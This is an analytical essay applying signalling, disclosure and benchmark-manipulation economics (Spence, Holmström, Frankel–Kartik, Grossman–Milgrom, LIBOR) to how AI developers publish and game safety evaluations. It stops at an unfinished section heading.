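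A costly signal is an action that costs a developer more if its system is less safe. For example, some developers offer bounties for jailbreaks, and a developer with weak safeguards can expect to pay them more often. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, which is one that works on many questions.

Verifiable disclosure means publishing a result that others can check. A developer can stay silent, but it can't publish a false result without risking exposure. For example, it might publish its model's refusal rate along with the prompts, the scoring code and the exact version of the model, so that anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

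Some claims are hard to classify as costly signals or cheap talk. A pledge to pause development if systems approach certain danger thresholds is a costly signal only if the developer loses something by breaking it. In July 2026, the Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic nevertheless kept its overall C+ and its first place. If customers also penalized the developers only mildly, the pledges were close to cheap talk from the start.

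### When a costly signal works

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how education can reveal a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing useful. For this to work, education must be easier or less expensive for able workers than for others. The corresponding condition for a safety test is that passing must be easier or less expensive for safer developers.

Suppose half of all developers are safe. A contract with a safe developer is worth 10 to customers, and one with an unsafe developer is worth 4. Customers pay what they expect a contract to be worth, so without a test they pay every developer 7. Now suppose there is a test that a safe developer can pass at a cost of 2. The outcome depends on how much it costs an unsafe developer to pass.

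| Cost of passing for an unsafe developer | Who passes | Safe developers among those that pass | Price customers pay a developer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only safe developers | 100% | 10 |
| 4.5 | All safe developers and a third of unsafe ones | 75% | 8.5 |
| 1 | Everyone | 50% | 7 |

If passing costs an unsafe developer 8, it keeps only 2 of the 10 that customers pay, so it prefers to earn 4 without a pass. A safe developer passes and keeps 8, so customers can be certain that a developer with a pass is safe.

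If passing costs unsafe developers only 1, they have found a cheap way to game the test, perhaps by drilling their models on its format. Everyone passes, so customers learn nothing from a pass and again pay 7. After costs, safe developers keep 5 and unsafe ones keep 6, which is less than either would have had without the test. No developer gains by opting out alone, because customers would assume that a developer without a pass is unsafe and pay it only 4.

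An unsafe developer's cost of 4.5 satisfies Spence's condition, but it is too close to a safe developer's cost to deter gaming. If only safe developers passed, an unsafe one could spend 4.5 to gain 6. Unsafe developers therefore game the test until the price for a pass drops to 8.5, where gaming is no longer profitable. If a harder test doubled the costs to 4 and 9, only safe developers would pass, although they would keep just 6 after the cost of passing. But if gaming makes passing cost unsafe developers less than safe ones, a harder test can't help, because any pass worth the cost to a safe developer is also worth it to an unsafe one.

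Real bounties only weakly meet the condition. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. A company of that size could afford the offer even if it expected to pay. Participants also had to keep their findings confidential, so outsiders can't learn from the participants how well the safeguards held.

### Inflation that fools nobody

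Readers who know that every developer inflates its scores can subtract the inflation. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this situation in his work on career concerns. Employers don't know how able a manager is and judge her by her results, which depend on both her ability and her effort. She works harder to look more able, which economists call signal jamming. The employers expect this and allow for it, so she deceives no one, but they would underrate her if she worked less.

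Suppose two developers' models would score 60 and 70 without special preparation. A developer gains 1 unit for each additional point of safety that readers believe in, and loses a²/20 units by adding a points to its score. The loss from adding one more point is then about a/10, so both developers stop at 10 added points, which lose each of them 5 units and raise their scores to 70 and 80. Readers who know the formula for the loss subtract 10 and arrive at 60 and 70, the scores they would have seen without inflation.

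Neither developer can safely stop inflating its score. If the weaker one submitted its honest 60, readers would still subtract 10 and assume the true score was 50, so the developer would save 5 but lose 10. When both inflate, their ranking and the gap between them stay the same, but each has wasted 5. In Holmström's model, the manager's extra effort at least produces something, whereas a developer that drills for a test may improve only its score.

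If scores also contain chance variation, readers rely on them less, so developers waste less. For example, if careful readers credit developers with only 0.8 points of safety for each extra point of score, developers add 8 points instead of 10, at a cost of 3.2. Holmström also found that a manager's incentive fades as her record grows, because each new result changes her employers' opinion less. This may give AI developers little relief, because they replace their models often and a good record for last year's model is only partial evidence about this year's.

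The argument depends on readers knowing how much to subtract from the scores. A regulator that knew both scores were 10 points too high could raise its pass mark to match, but a customer who didn't know would overrate both models.

### When developers differ in their ability to game

Readers can't subtract the effect of gaming from a score if it varies between developers in ways they don't know. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more. Observers see only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, the action becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

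A simple version of the model appears in their later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Applied to AI developers, it reads

x = η + mβγ

The published score is x, the score without any gaming is η, and the developer's gaming ability is γ. β is the weight on the score in the observer's decision, and m measures the stakes and how easy the score is to manipulate. If every developer had the same γ, observers could subtract the same amount from every score, as in signal jamming. When γ varies, higher stakes increase the differences in how much developers' scores are inflated.

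Suppose η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Differences in η then account for 80% of the variance in scores if mβ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1, and 20% if it is 2. η is itself only what an honest test would show, which may differ from latent safety if the test is poor.

Frankel and Kartik point out that showing the same actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For example, researchers might use a test that developers have only a modest incentive to game (mβ = 0.5). If insurers then start setting premiums by the same test and this doubles the incentive, the researchers' share drops from 80% to 50%.

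Scores become less informative when some developers' skill at raising them has little to do with safety. Inflation alone doesn't cause this loss of information. In the standard signalling model, inflated scores could still reveal exactly how safe every developer was if safer developers always needed less effort to gain each further point.

### Giving the score less weight

An observer who relies on the score encourages gaming, so Frankel and Kartik recommend relying on it less. In their numerical example, m and both variances are 1, and η and γ are unrelated. A naive observer who had seen only honest scores would give them a weight of 1. Developers would respond by gaming, and the best weight for the resulting scores would be only 0.5. At that weight developers would game less, and the best weight would rise to 0.8. These adjustments would continue until the weight settled at about 0.68,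 which is the best weight for the scores it produces.

The observer can do better still by committing in advance to a weight of about 0.59. Lowering the weight a little from 0.68 makes each decision slightly worse given the current scores, but it also reduces gaming, and the resulting improvement in the scores' accuracy outweighs that loss.

Under Frankel and Kartik's formula, and assuming that the observer also subtracts average inflation, the mean squared error is 1.00 both for an observer who ignores the scores and for a naive observer who gives them a weight of 1. It falls to 0.32 at a weight of 0.68, which repeated adjustment would reach, and to 0.29 at 0.59, the best weight to commit to. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing for gaming at all, and the commitment reduces the remaining error by about 9%. When η and γ are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of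 the weight that repeated adjustment would reach.

Keeping the commitment makes the observer's estimates less accurate. Once developers have submitted their scores, switching to a weight of 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26. Under the committed weight, a developer that scored 2 points above the average would get credit for 1.18 points, although the data would justify 1.48. But if the observer switches, developers will expect it next time and game more.

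A single customer can hardly use this remedy. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank in a competitive market would only put itself at a disadvantage by deliberately underusing credit scores. The same would hold for one hospital among thousands of buyers, because the weight it gives a safety metric has no noticeable effect on how much developers game the metric. A regulator, or a group of large buyers acting together, could commit to underweighting the metric.

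The remedy also rests on the assumption that effort spent on the score is pure gaming. If some of that effort makes AI systems safer, a lower weight also discourages real improvement, and the model doesn't include that loss. The best weight can also exceed the naive value of 1. If less safe developers are better at gaming, modest gaming narrows the gaps between scores, and a weight above 1 can widen them again. Even then, the best weight is lower than the one that repeated adjustment would reach.

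### Why silence might reveal everything

A developer can also choose not to publish a score. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this should rarely help. Applied to safety tests, their argument has five premises:

1. Every developer has a score, and readers know this.
2. Publishing a score costs nothing.
3. Readers can verify a published score, so nobody can publish a false one.
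4. Every developer wants readers to believe that its score is as high as possible.
5. Readers notice silence and ask which developers would have chosen it.

In a hypothetical case, four developers have scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Readers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If nobody published, readers would expect 60 from each. The developer with 90 can do better by publishing, since publishing is free and readers will believe the score. Readers then know that the three silent developers have 70, 50 and 30, and expect 50 from each. Now the developer with 70 gains by publishing, which leads readers to expect 40 from each of the remaining two. The developer with 50 therefore publishes as well. Readers conclude that the last silent developer has 30, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

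Economists call this unravelling. No law has forced anyone to publish, but readers end up knowing every score.

Ronald Dye changed the first premise in 1985 by supposing that some firms have nothing to disclose. Let half of all developers have no test result, for reasons unrelated to their safety, and let the others have scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 in equal numbers. Readers can't tell a developer that is hiding a result from one that has none. If the developers with 90 and 70 publish, the silent ones consist of

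- half of all developers, which have no result and would have averaged 60;
- an eighth with a score of 50;
- an eighth with a score of 30.

The average among silent developers is (0.5 × 60 + 0.125 × 50 + 0.125 × 30) / 0.75, or about 53. Developers with 50 or 30 are better off silent, while a developer with 70 still gains by publishing, so unravelling stops halfway. A third of the silent developers are hiding a result, which lowers the reputation of those that have no result by almost 7 points.

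Developers can hide less when testing is more common. If only a tenth of developers had no result, readers would take silence to mean a score of about 39, so a developer that scored 50 would publish. As long as fewer than a third have no result, only developers that scored 30 withhold theirs. Requiring developers to state whether they had run a test could therefore lead many to publish their results, even if publication stayed optional.

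### What developers actually publish

The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* can help check this argument. It records which tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour nine developers had reported for a leading model by June 3, 2026.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Scheming or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
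| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

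Most of these results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model. The amount of testing behind a "yes" can vary widely. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI listed seven kinds of internal test, as well as outside evaluations and a bounty. xAI used the same two tests, one for honesty and one for sycophancy, to cover both misalignment and manipulation. A "no" may be slightly too harsh, since the Institute elsewhere credits Alibaba with openness about its model's tendency to misbehave.

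Four of the nine developers published none of these risk assessments, so unravelling is far from complete. Each of Grossman and Milgrom's premises fails to some extent.

Readers often don't know whether a developer has an unpublished result. In human uplift trials, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI model. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, and its system card for Opus 4.7 makes clear that the evaluation of that model didn't include any. OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since it released GPT-5. Readers can conclude that Anthropic had no new result to report, but OpenAI's silence alone could mean either that it ran no trial or that it ran one and didn't publish the result.

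Publishing can also have drawbacks. Details of a test on biological weapons could help someone build one, and the Institute notes that companies may cite this danger to limit what they disclose. Even a moderate drawback can stop the unravelling. In the example with four developers, suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 12 points of reputation. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, but the one with 50 would gain only 10 points by separating itself from the one with 30, so both stay silent.

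Verification is the premise with the least support. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. It found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of any of the nine developers' own safety evaluations, and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. When nobody can repeat a test, observers partly have to take the published score on trust, and even a true score may be the best of several tries.

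Developers don't always want the score that looks safest. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but presented the result as a capability, not as part of a risk assessment. A high score on such a test can attract customers and also worry regulators. If a developer doesn't publish its score, readers who don't know which audience it cares about more can't tell whether it is hiding a high score or a low one.

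The last premise, that readers treat silence with suspicion, holds for some expert readers. All four developers with no "yes" in the table got an F for risk assessment. But the reviewers disagreed about what silence meant on whistleblowing and governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation there. The Institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Ordinary customers, who may never open a system card, are unlikely to find this easier.

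Suspicious graders may also fail to reward candour. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and admitted that it had commissioned no external testing before release, but it received the same F for risk assessment as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which didn't answer. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies covered in the Winter 2025 edition took part in the survey. Five of nine answered in 2026. The number hasn't risen, even though the Institute publishes the names of companies that answer, so readers can see which ones didn't.

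The transparency index doesn't show unravelling either. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from stricter grading. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The spread between companies is better evidence, with IBM scoring 95 while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

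Wan and colleagues also found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that they scored all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. In the unravelling argument, by contrast, the best developers are the first to face pressure to publish, and the pressure then spreads to weaker ones. The index's scores also depend on companies' ability to game them, since companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the graders scored considerably higher.

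Disclosure laws can replace some of this missing pressure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But the duty covers assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, so a developer with a narrow framework will have fewer results to report. Readers will have to judge from the framework what the developer chose not to test.

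### Results that rivals can reveal

If a developer hides a bad result, someone else may still be able to publish it. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica asked when competition between several senders of information leaves the receiver better informed. They found that each sender must be able to supply, on its own, any further information that the senders could have supplied together. Competition then can't leave the receiver with less information than collusion would.

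In the earlier case, half of all developers have no result and readers take silence to mean a score of 53. If a developer is hiding a score of 30, a rival that can run the same test on the developer's model can publish that score and lower the developer's reputation by 23 points. The rival has no reason to publish a score of 90, but the developer will publish that itself, so every result comes out.

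Testing by rivals works best for open-weight models and for tests that anyone can run through a public interface. It fails when only the developer has the necessary access. For example, several tests in the system cards used versions of a model without its usual refusals, which a developer may share with chosen evaluators but not with competitors. Readers must also be able to check what a rival publishes, because the rival has an incentive to exaggerate.

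Developers could also agree not to publicize each other's weaknesses. They might not even need to discuss it, since a company that exposes a competitor can expect the competitor to do the same. If one jailbreak works on every model, no developer gains a lead by publishing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competition is at least as informative as collusion, but this offers little reassurance if the developers do collude. The similar transparency scores of the Forum's members are not evidence of collusion, because companies that face the same incentives will often behave alike without any agreement.

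### What comparison with peers can remove

Rivals also help readers interpret a developer's score just by taking the same test. Holmström pointed out that comparing people's performance is useful when the same outside events affect all their results. A salesperson's falling sales are weaker evidence of poor work if everyone else's fell too. For safety scores, the shared influence might be an easy set of questions, a lenient judge or a leak of test items into every developer's training data.

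A regulator can judge a developer more accurately by subtracting its peers' average score from its own, but only if there are enough peers. Suppose latent safety has a variance of 1, a shared influence on all scores has a variance of 1, and chance variation specific to each developer has a variance of 0.25. The developer's safety then accounts for 44% of the variance in its score. Subtracting the average score of eight other developers removes the shared influence and raises this share to 71%. With only one other developer, the share would drop to 40%, because the difference between the two scores depends equally on both developers' safety.

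Relative scores still reflect anything that affects developers unequally, such as differences in gaming ability. They also leave out real progress that developers share. If every model became 10 points safer, the relative scores would stay the same, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether any model is safe enough.

The collusion objection is more serious here. If only relative scores count, developers can all do less and keep their places. Sometimes this is harmless. In the signal-jamming example, an agreement not to drill for the test would save each developer 5, and readers who knew of it would learn just as much. But an agreement to cut back equally on real safety work would also leave the relative scores unchanged, so readers couldn't tell from the comparison which agreement had been made. Developers may not need an agreement to cut back together. The Institute's reviewers criticised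 safety frameworks that allow a company to relax its requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones, and warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

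## How far one developer or several together can move an aggregate

Observers often combine many results into one aggregate, such as an average for the whole field or an overall score for each developer. The formula they choose determines how easily developers can move the aggregate. A developer's influence is how much the aggregate changes when the developer changes its own entry by one point.

In a simple mean of n developers' scores, each developer has an influence of 1/n. In a mean weighted by use, a developer's influence is its share of use. The median of an odd number of scores is the middle one, so the developer with that score has an influence of 1 and the others have none. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If k scores remain, each of those developers has an influence of 1/k and the others have none.

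For the median and the trimmed mean, these values hold only while the scores stay in the same order. Suppose five developers score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest scores are all 75.

| Change in the scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rises to 100 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 rises to 78 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3 |
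| 60 and 70 both rise to 100 | +14 | +15 | +15 |
| All five rise by 10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

When the top-scoring developer gains 10 points, the median and the trimmed mean stay the same. The lowest-scoring developer can move both by passing the developers in the middle, but it can't lift the median above 80 on its own, however high it scores. Two developers together can lift the median to 90, and in the table they move the median further than the mean. Three of the five could move the median by any amount.

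Robust averages such as the median resist a few outliers, but they can't correct for inflation that all developers share. Any average that rises by 10 points when every system becomes 10 points safer will also rise by 10 points when every developer inflates its score by 10.

An outlier may also be the most important result. If the lowest score fell from 60 to 20, that developer's users would be in much more danger, but the median would stay at 75 and the mean would fall by 8 points. If that developer accounted for half of all use, a usage-weighted mean would fall by 20 points and better reflect the safety of a typical session. But the developer could also raise the weighted mean by 9 points by inflating its score from 60 to 78.

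### Tests as voters

A developer's overall score on several tests is also an aggregate, and the developer can raise it by working on only some of the tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyse this as an election. Each task in a benchmark is a voter that ranks the models, which are the candidates. Training a model on a task's data, a form of deliberate contamination, corresponds to bribing that voter to rank the model higher.

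Gordienko and colleagues then count the tasks a developer must train on to put its model in first place. They assume that training affects only that model, gives it a perfect score on the chosen tasks and doesn't lower its scores on the others. Training on leaked data usually helps less than this, so a real developer would probably have to train on more tasks.

The count depends on how the benchmark combines the tasks. The most common rule is the arithmetic mean of the scores. Another is mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks.

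Suppose 101 models take ten tasks. The leader scores 90 and comes first on every task, while a contender scores 80 and ranks in the middle on each. Under the arithmetic mean, the contender is 100 points behind in total and gains 20 points on each task it trains on, so it draws level after training on five tasks. Under mean win rate, the leader beats 100 models on each task and the contender beats 50, a total gap of 500 wins. Training on a task gives the contender 50 more wins and takes one from the leader, which narrows the gap by 51, so the contender has to train on all ten tasks to close it.

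Gordienko and colleagues applied four rules to two capability benchmarks. For BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks, they used results for 4,507 models. For MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, they used results for 22 models, taken from the Stanford evaluation project HELM. They treated each model in turn as the one whose developer cheats. The table gives the median number of tasks the developer must cheat on to reach first place. The remaining rule, pairwise majority, requires the winner to equal or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

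| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate on both benchmarks. The median was no harder to manipulate than the mean on BIG-Bench Hard, because a developer only has to reach the best rival's median score on half of the tasks.

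These figures describe a typical model, which starts far behind the leader. Manipulation matters more among models near the top, where the aggregation rules differ less. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could take or keep first place under the arithmetic mean by training on at most five tasks. About 22 could under mean win rate, and about 15 could under pairwise majority, the most resistant rule by this measure. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under the mean. Only one could under mean win rate, and that must be the leader, which needs no training to stay first. The difference on MMLU is very uncertain because there are so few models.

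Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. This does little to protect a benchmark, because a developer doesn't need the smallest set, only one small enough to train on, and fast methods can find approximate answers. Real benchmarks are also small. With 24 tasks there are about 16.8 million possible sets, and standard software found the exact minimum for every model in the study. Under the arithmetic mean, the problem is easy because the developer can start with the task where its model can gain most and work down the list until it has made up the difference.

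Mean win rate, like other relative scores, can't show progress that all models share. HELM adopted it because its tests used different scales, but switched to the mean score for a new benchmark in 2025. Its operators objected that win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison and that small changes in scores can have large effects. Because of that dependence, someone could also manipulate the rankings by adding copies of a model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated this with votes from LMArena, whose ranking method has the same weakness. Adding ten copies of one model was enough to raise another by 15 places.

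### When more than one developer trains on the tasks

This analysis assumes that only one developer manipulates the aggregate and that its rivals change nothing. If rivals also train on the tasks, the number of tasks a developer needs can go up or down.

The number of tasks the contender must train on to draw level goes up when the leader responds. In the example with ten tasks, the contender could draw level under the arithmetic mean by training on five. If the leader trains on the same five, it averages 95 and the contender 90. If the leader trains on all ten, the contender can only draw level by doing the same, and the benchmark then no longer distinguishes the two. The rank-competition game describes the same race, but in units of effort rather than whole tasks.

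The ranking becomes easier for a developer to manipulate when everyone has already trained on some of the tasks, for instance because the answers have spread into common training data. If all models score 100 on six of the ten tasks, only the other four affect the ranking. The leader's total advantage shrinks from 100 points to 40, and the contender needs to train on only two more tasks instead of five.

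Developers could also help each other if the aggregate is mean win rate, because an ally's model can lower the leader's score by beating it on some tasks. Under the arithmetic mean, an ally can't lower the leader's score, so it can't help the contender. Suppose five models take ten tasks, and the leader comes first and the contender second on every one. The leader has 40 wins and the contender has 30. If the contender is trained on four tasks and comes first on them, it still trails by 34 to 36. If an ally also trains its model on those four tasks, and that model places just below the contender, the leader loses four more wins and the contender comes first overall by 34 to 32.

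Help from allies has less effect in a large comparison, because each ally takes only one win per task from the leader. But safety comparisons often cover fewer than a dozen developers. The aggregation rule that best resists a single manipulator may therefore be a poor choice when developers cooperate or when one developer enters several models.

The two benchmarks measure capability, and the study doesn't show that any developer trained on their data. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, for example, averages only six tests. If each counts equally, a 30-point improvement on one test moves the index by 5 points, as much as a 5-point improvement on all six.

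### Weights and missing entries in a safety index

The builders of a composite safety index must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Suppose an index has only two domains, and one developer leads another by a points in the first and trails by b points in the second. The developer that leads in the first domain ranks higher overall when that domain's weight is more than b/(a + b). With a lead of 1 point and a deficit of 2, the weight must exceed two thirds.

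The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows how much the choice of weights can matter. According to the July 2026 edition, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had each reported four of five kinds of risk test. An index that weighted the five equally would put these three developers level, behind only Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI and Meta hadn't reported tests of manipulation, and xAI hadn't reported tests of automated AI research, so doubling the weight on manipulation would put xAI ahead of the other two, while doubling the weight on automated AI research would put it behind them.

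In the Institute's full index, which also covers other domains, xAI ranks below two developers that reported none of these tests. It is reasonable to rank developers either way, but a reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell how much of xAI's position comes from its conduct rather than the index's weighting.

Even with equal weights, a test affects the ranking more when its scores are more spread out. If all developers score between 90 and 92 on one test and between 20 and 80 on another, the second will decide almost every place. Rescaling the results so that each test has the same spread would fix this, but would also turn trivial differences on the first test into large ones.

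Missing results require another choice. Suppose developer A scores 90 on two tests and doesn't report a third, while B reports 80, 80 and 60, an average of 73.3. On the third test, the developers that reported a score averaged 60 and the lowest scored 30. A's overall score is then

- 60 if the index counts the missing result as zero;
- 70 if it uses the lowest reported score;
- 80 if it uses the average reported score;
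- 90 if it ignores the missing result.

A ranks below B under the first two rules and above it under the other two.

How an index handles missing results also affects what developers choose to report. If the index ignores them, a developer gains by withholding any score below the average of its others. If the index fills gaps with the average of other developers' scores, a developer gains by withholding any score below that average. Filling gaps with zero or the lowest score removes the gain from withholding a score, but it is unfair to a developer that had a good reason not to run the test.

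An index can also leave out any developer with incomplete results, as Gordienko and colleagues did with one of HELM's 23 models. The remaining models keep their scores and order under the arithmetic mean, but their order can change under mean win rate. A developer might therefore affect its rivals' ranking by withholding one of its own results.

### How banks moved LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, is a well-documented case of contributors moving a shared figure. It was a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another, and it determined payments on mortgages, other loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a rate or a price. For each currency, a panel of banks stated the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011, and LIBOR was the average of the middle eight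 rates.

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes two kinds of misconduct. Between 2005 and 2008, the bank often adjusted its LIBOR submissions at the request of its derivatives traders, who profited from small movements in the rate. It also tried to influence other banks' submissions. During the financial crisis, it lowered its own submissions because journalists had taken its high rates as a sign that it was short of cash. In a later report, the regulator called the first kind "trader manipulation" and the second "lowballing".

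A single bank could move LIBOR even though the calculation left out extreme submissions, contrary to what many people believed. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) explains how, using the Australian dollar rate of June 29, 2012. Seven banks submitted rates, and LIBOR was the average of the middle five. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest, at 4.03%, the calculation would still have left out its submission. But the second-lowest rate, 3.99%, would also have dropped out, and the previously excluded 4.03% would have replaced it. The average would have risen by 0.04/5, or 0.008 percentage points.

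A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is 0.8 basis points. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR or its euro counterpart, Euribor, moved.

Eisl and colleagues repeated the calculation for every day from January 2005 to June 2012. They moved the lowest one or three submissions up to the highest and measured the average effect in basis points.

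| Rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | One bank | Three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Each bank had less influence on larger panels. Three banks together had slightly more than three times the effect of one. Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have cut the effect by about a third. Choosing one submission at random would not have reduced the average effect.

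Banks also had more influence when honest submissions were further apart. Three banks could have moved the US dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 afterwards, when the crisis had widened the differences between banks. A trimmed mean is therefore easier to move when contributors disagree more, and people may depend on it most at those times.

The submissions alone gave investigators little proof because banks often moved from the top of the panel to the bottom for innocent reasons, so prosecutors relied on emails and phone calls. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* on another bank, RBS, also found that RBS had colluded with other panel banks and with brokers over the yen and Swiss franc rates. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports researchers' conclusion that both LIBOR and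 Euribor would remain open to collusion even after the reforms planned for that year.

### What a robust financial benchmark requires

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, ask how to calculate a benchmark from actual trades when some traders profit from moving it. In their model, a trade of size s has weight f(s) in the benchmark. A trader gains R for each unit it moves the benchmark, but loses γs for each unit it distorts the price of its own trade. It will therefore manipulate if R · f(s) is greater than γs for some size it could choose.

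To deter everyone, the weight f(s) must be no more than γs/R for the trader with the most to gain. With n traders, the average weight has to be 1/n. Full deterrence is therefore possible only if

largest R ≤ n · γ · average trade size

This condition fails when the market behind a benchmark is small compared with the contracts that depend on it. Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* cites an estimate by Duffie and Stein that daily trading in three-month dollar LIBOR derivatives was about 1,000 times as large as the underlying borrowing between banks. Duffie and Stein concluded that such a thin market can't support a benchmark used this heavily, whether banks submit estimates or actual trades.

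Duffie and Dworczak find that deterring all manipulation may not be worthwhile, even when it is possible. In one example with ten traders, the weights that deter everyone give a mean squared error of 0.167. Other weights let a fifth of traders manipulate but reduce the error to 0.160, because they make better use of the honest trades.

The best weighting gives almost no weight to small trades because they cost little to distort. The weight rises with trade size and then levels off, so that a trader with a lot to gain can't keep increasing their influence by making a trade larger. In practice, a weight proportional to trade size, up to a cap, works nearly as well.

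This design fails if traders can split a large trade into smaller ones and collect more total weight. If the administrator can't prevent splitting, Duffie and Dworczak recommend weighting every trade in proportion to its size. In another example, this weighting reduced the chance of a trader manipulating from 28% to 7% but raised the error from 0.142 to 0.19. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) adds that an administrator can collect trades over a longer period, so that each one has less influence.

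For a safety index, the same reasoning suggests giving little weight to small tests that developers can game easily, and limiting the weight of any single test, however large. The index's builders would also have to treat near-identical tests as one test, or a developer could gain influence by promoting several versions of a test on which it does well. But Duffie and Dworczak leave out collusion, and they don't examine medians or other rules that discount extreme prices.

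### Where the comparison with LIBOR breaks down

An AI developer usually wants to improve its own score rather than move the aggregate, as LIBOR traders wanted to do. The closer parallel is lowballing, in which a bank submitted a low borrowing rate to look healthy. Oxera's *LIBOR damages claims* (2018) points out that a bank doing this had no interest in the effect on LIBOR for its own sake. Trimming the average doesn't reduce this motive, because each bank's own rate is still published. One proposal was to delay publishing each bank's submission by three months, but customers choosing between AI developers need current scores for each one.

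Traders also wanted LIBOR higher on some days and lower on others, depending on their positions. Duffie and Dworczak assume that the two directions are equally likely, so manipulation makes their benchmark noisier without pushing it up or down on average. Nearly all AI developers want to look safer, so their inflated results push the aggregate in the same direction. The last row of the first table shows such a case, in which a robust average gives no protection.

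An evaluator can often run the safety test itself, whereas LIBOR's administrators had to rely on what banks told them. But the administrators could in principle check submissions against actual loans, and there is no similar record of how safe an AI system is. An evaluator also can't easily enlarge the panel, because there are not 43 leading developers to include. With nine developers, as in the Institute's index, a one-point change in one developer's score moves a simple average by 1/9 of a point.

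Developers would have a reason to raise the average itself if, for example, a legislature used the industry's average safety score to decide whether to regulate it. One of nine developers would have to inflate its own score by 9 points to raise the average by 1, and its eight rivals would benefit without inflating their own scores, so it might not bother acting alone. If all nine agreed to add 9 points each, the average would rise by 9, and using a median or a trimmed mean instead would not reveal the inflation.

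## Private tests and independent evaluators

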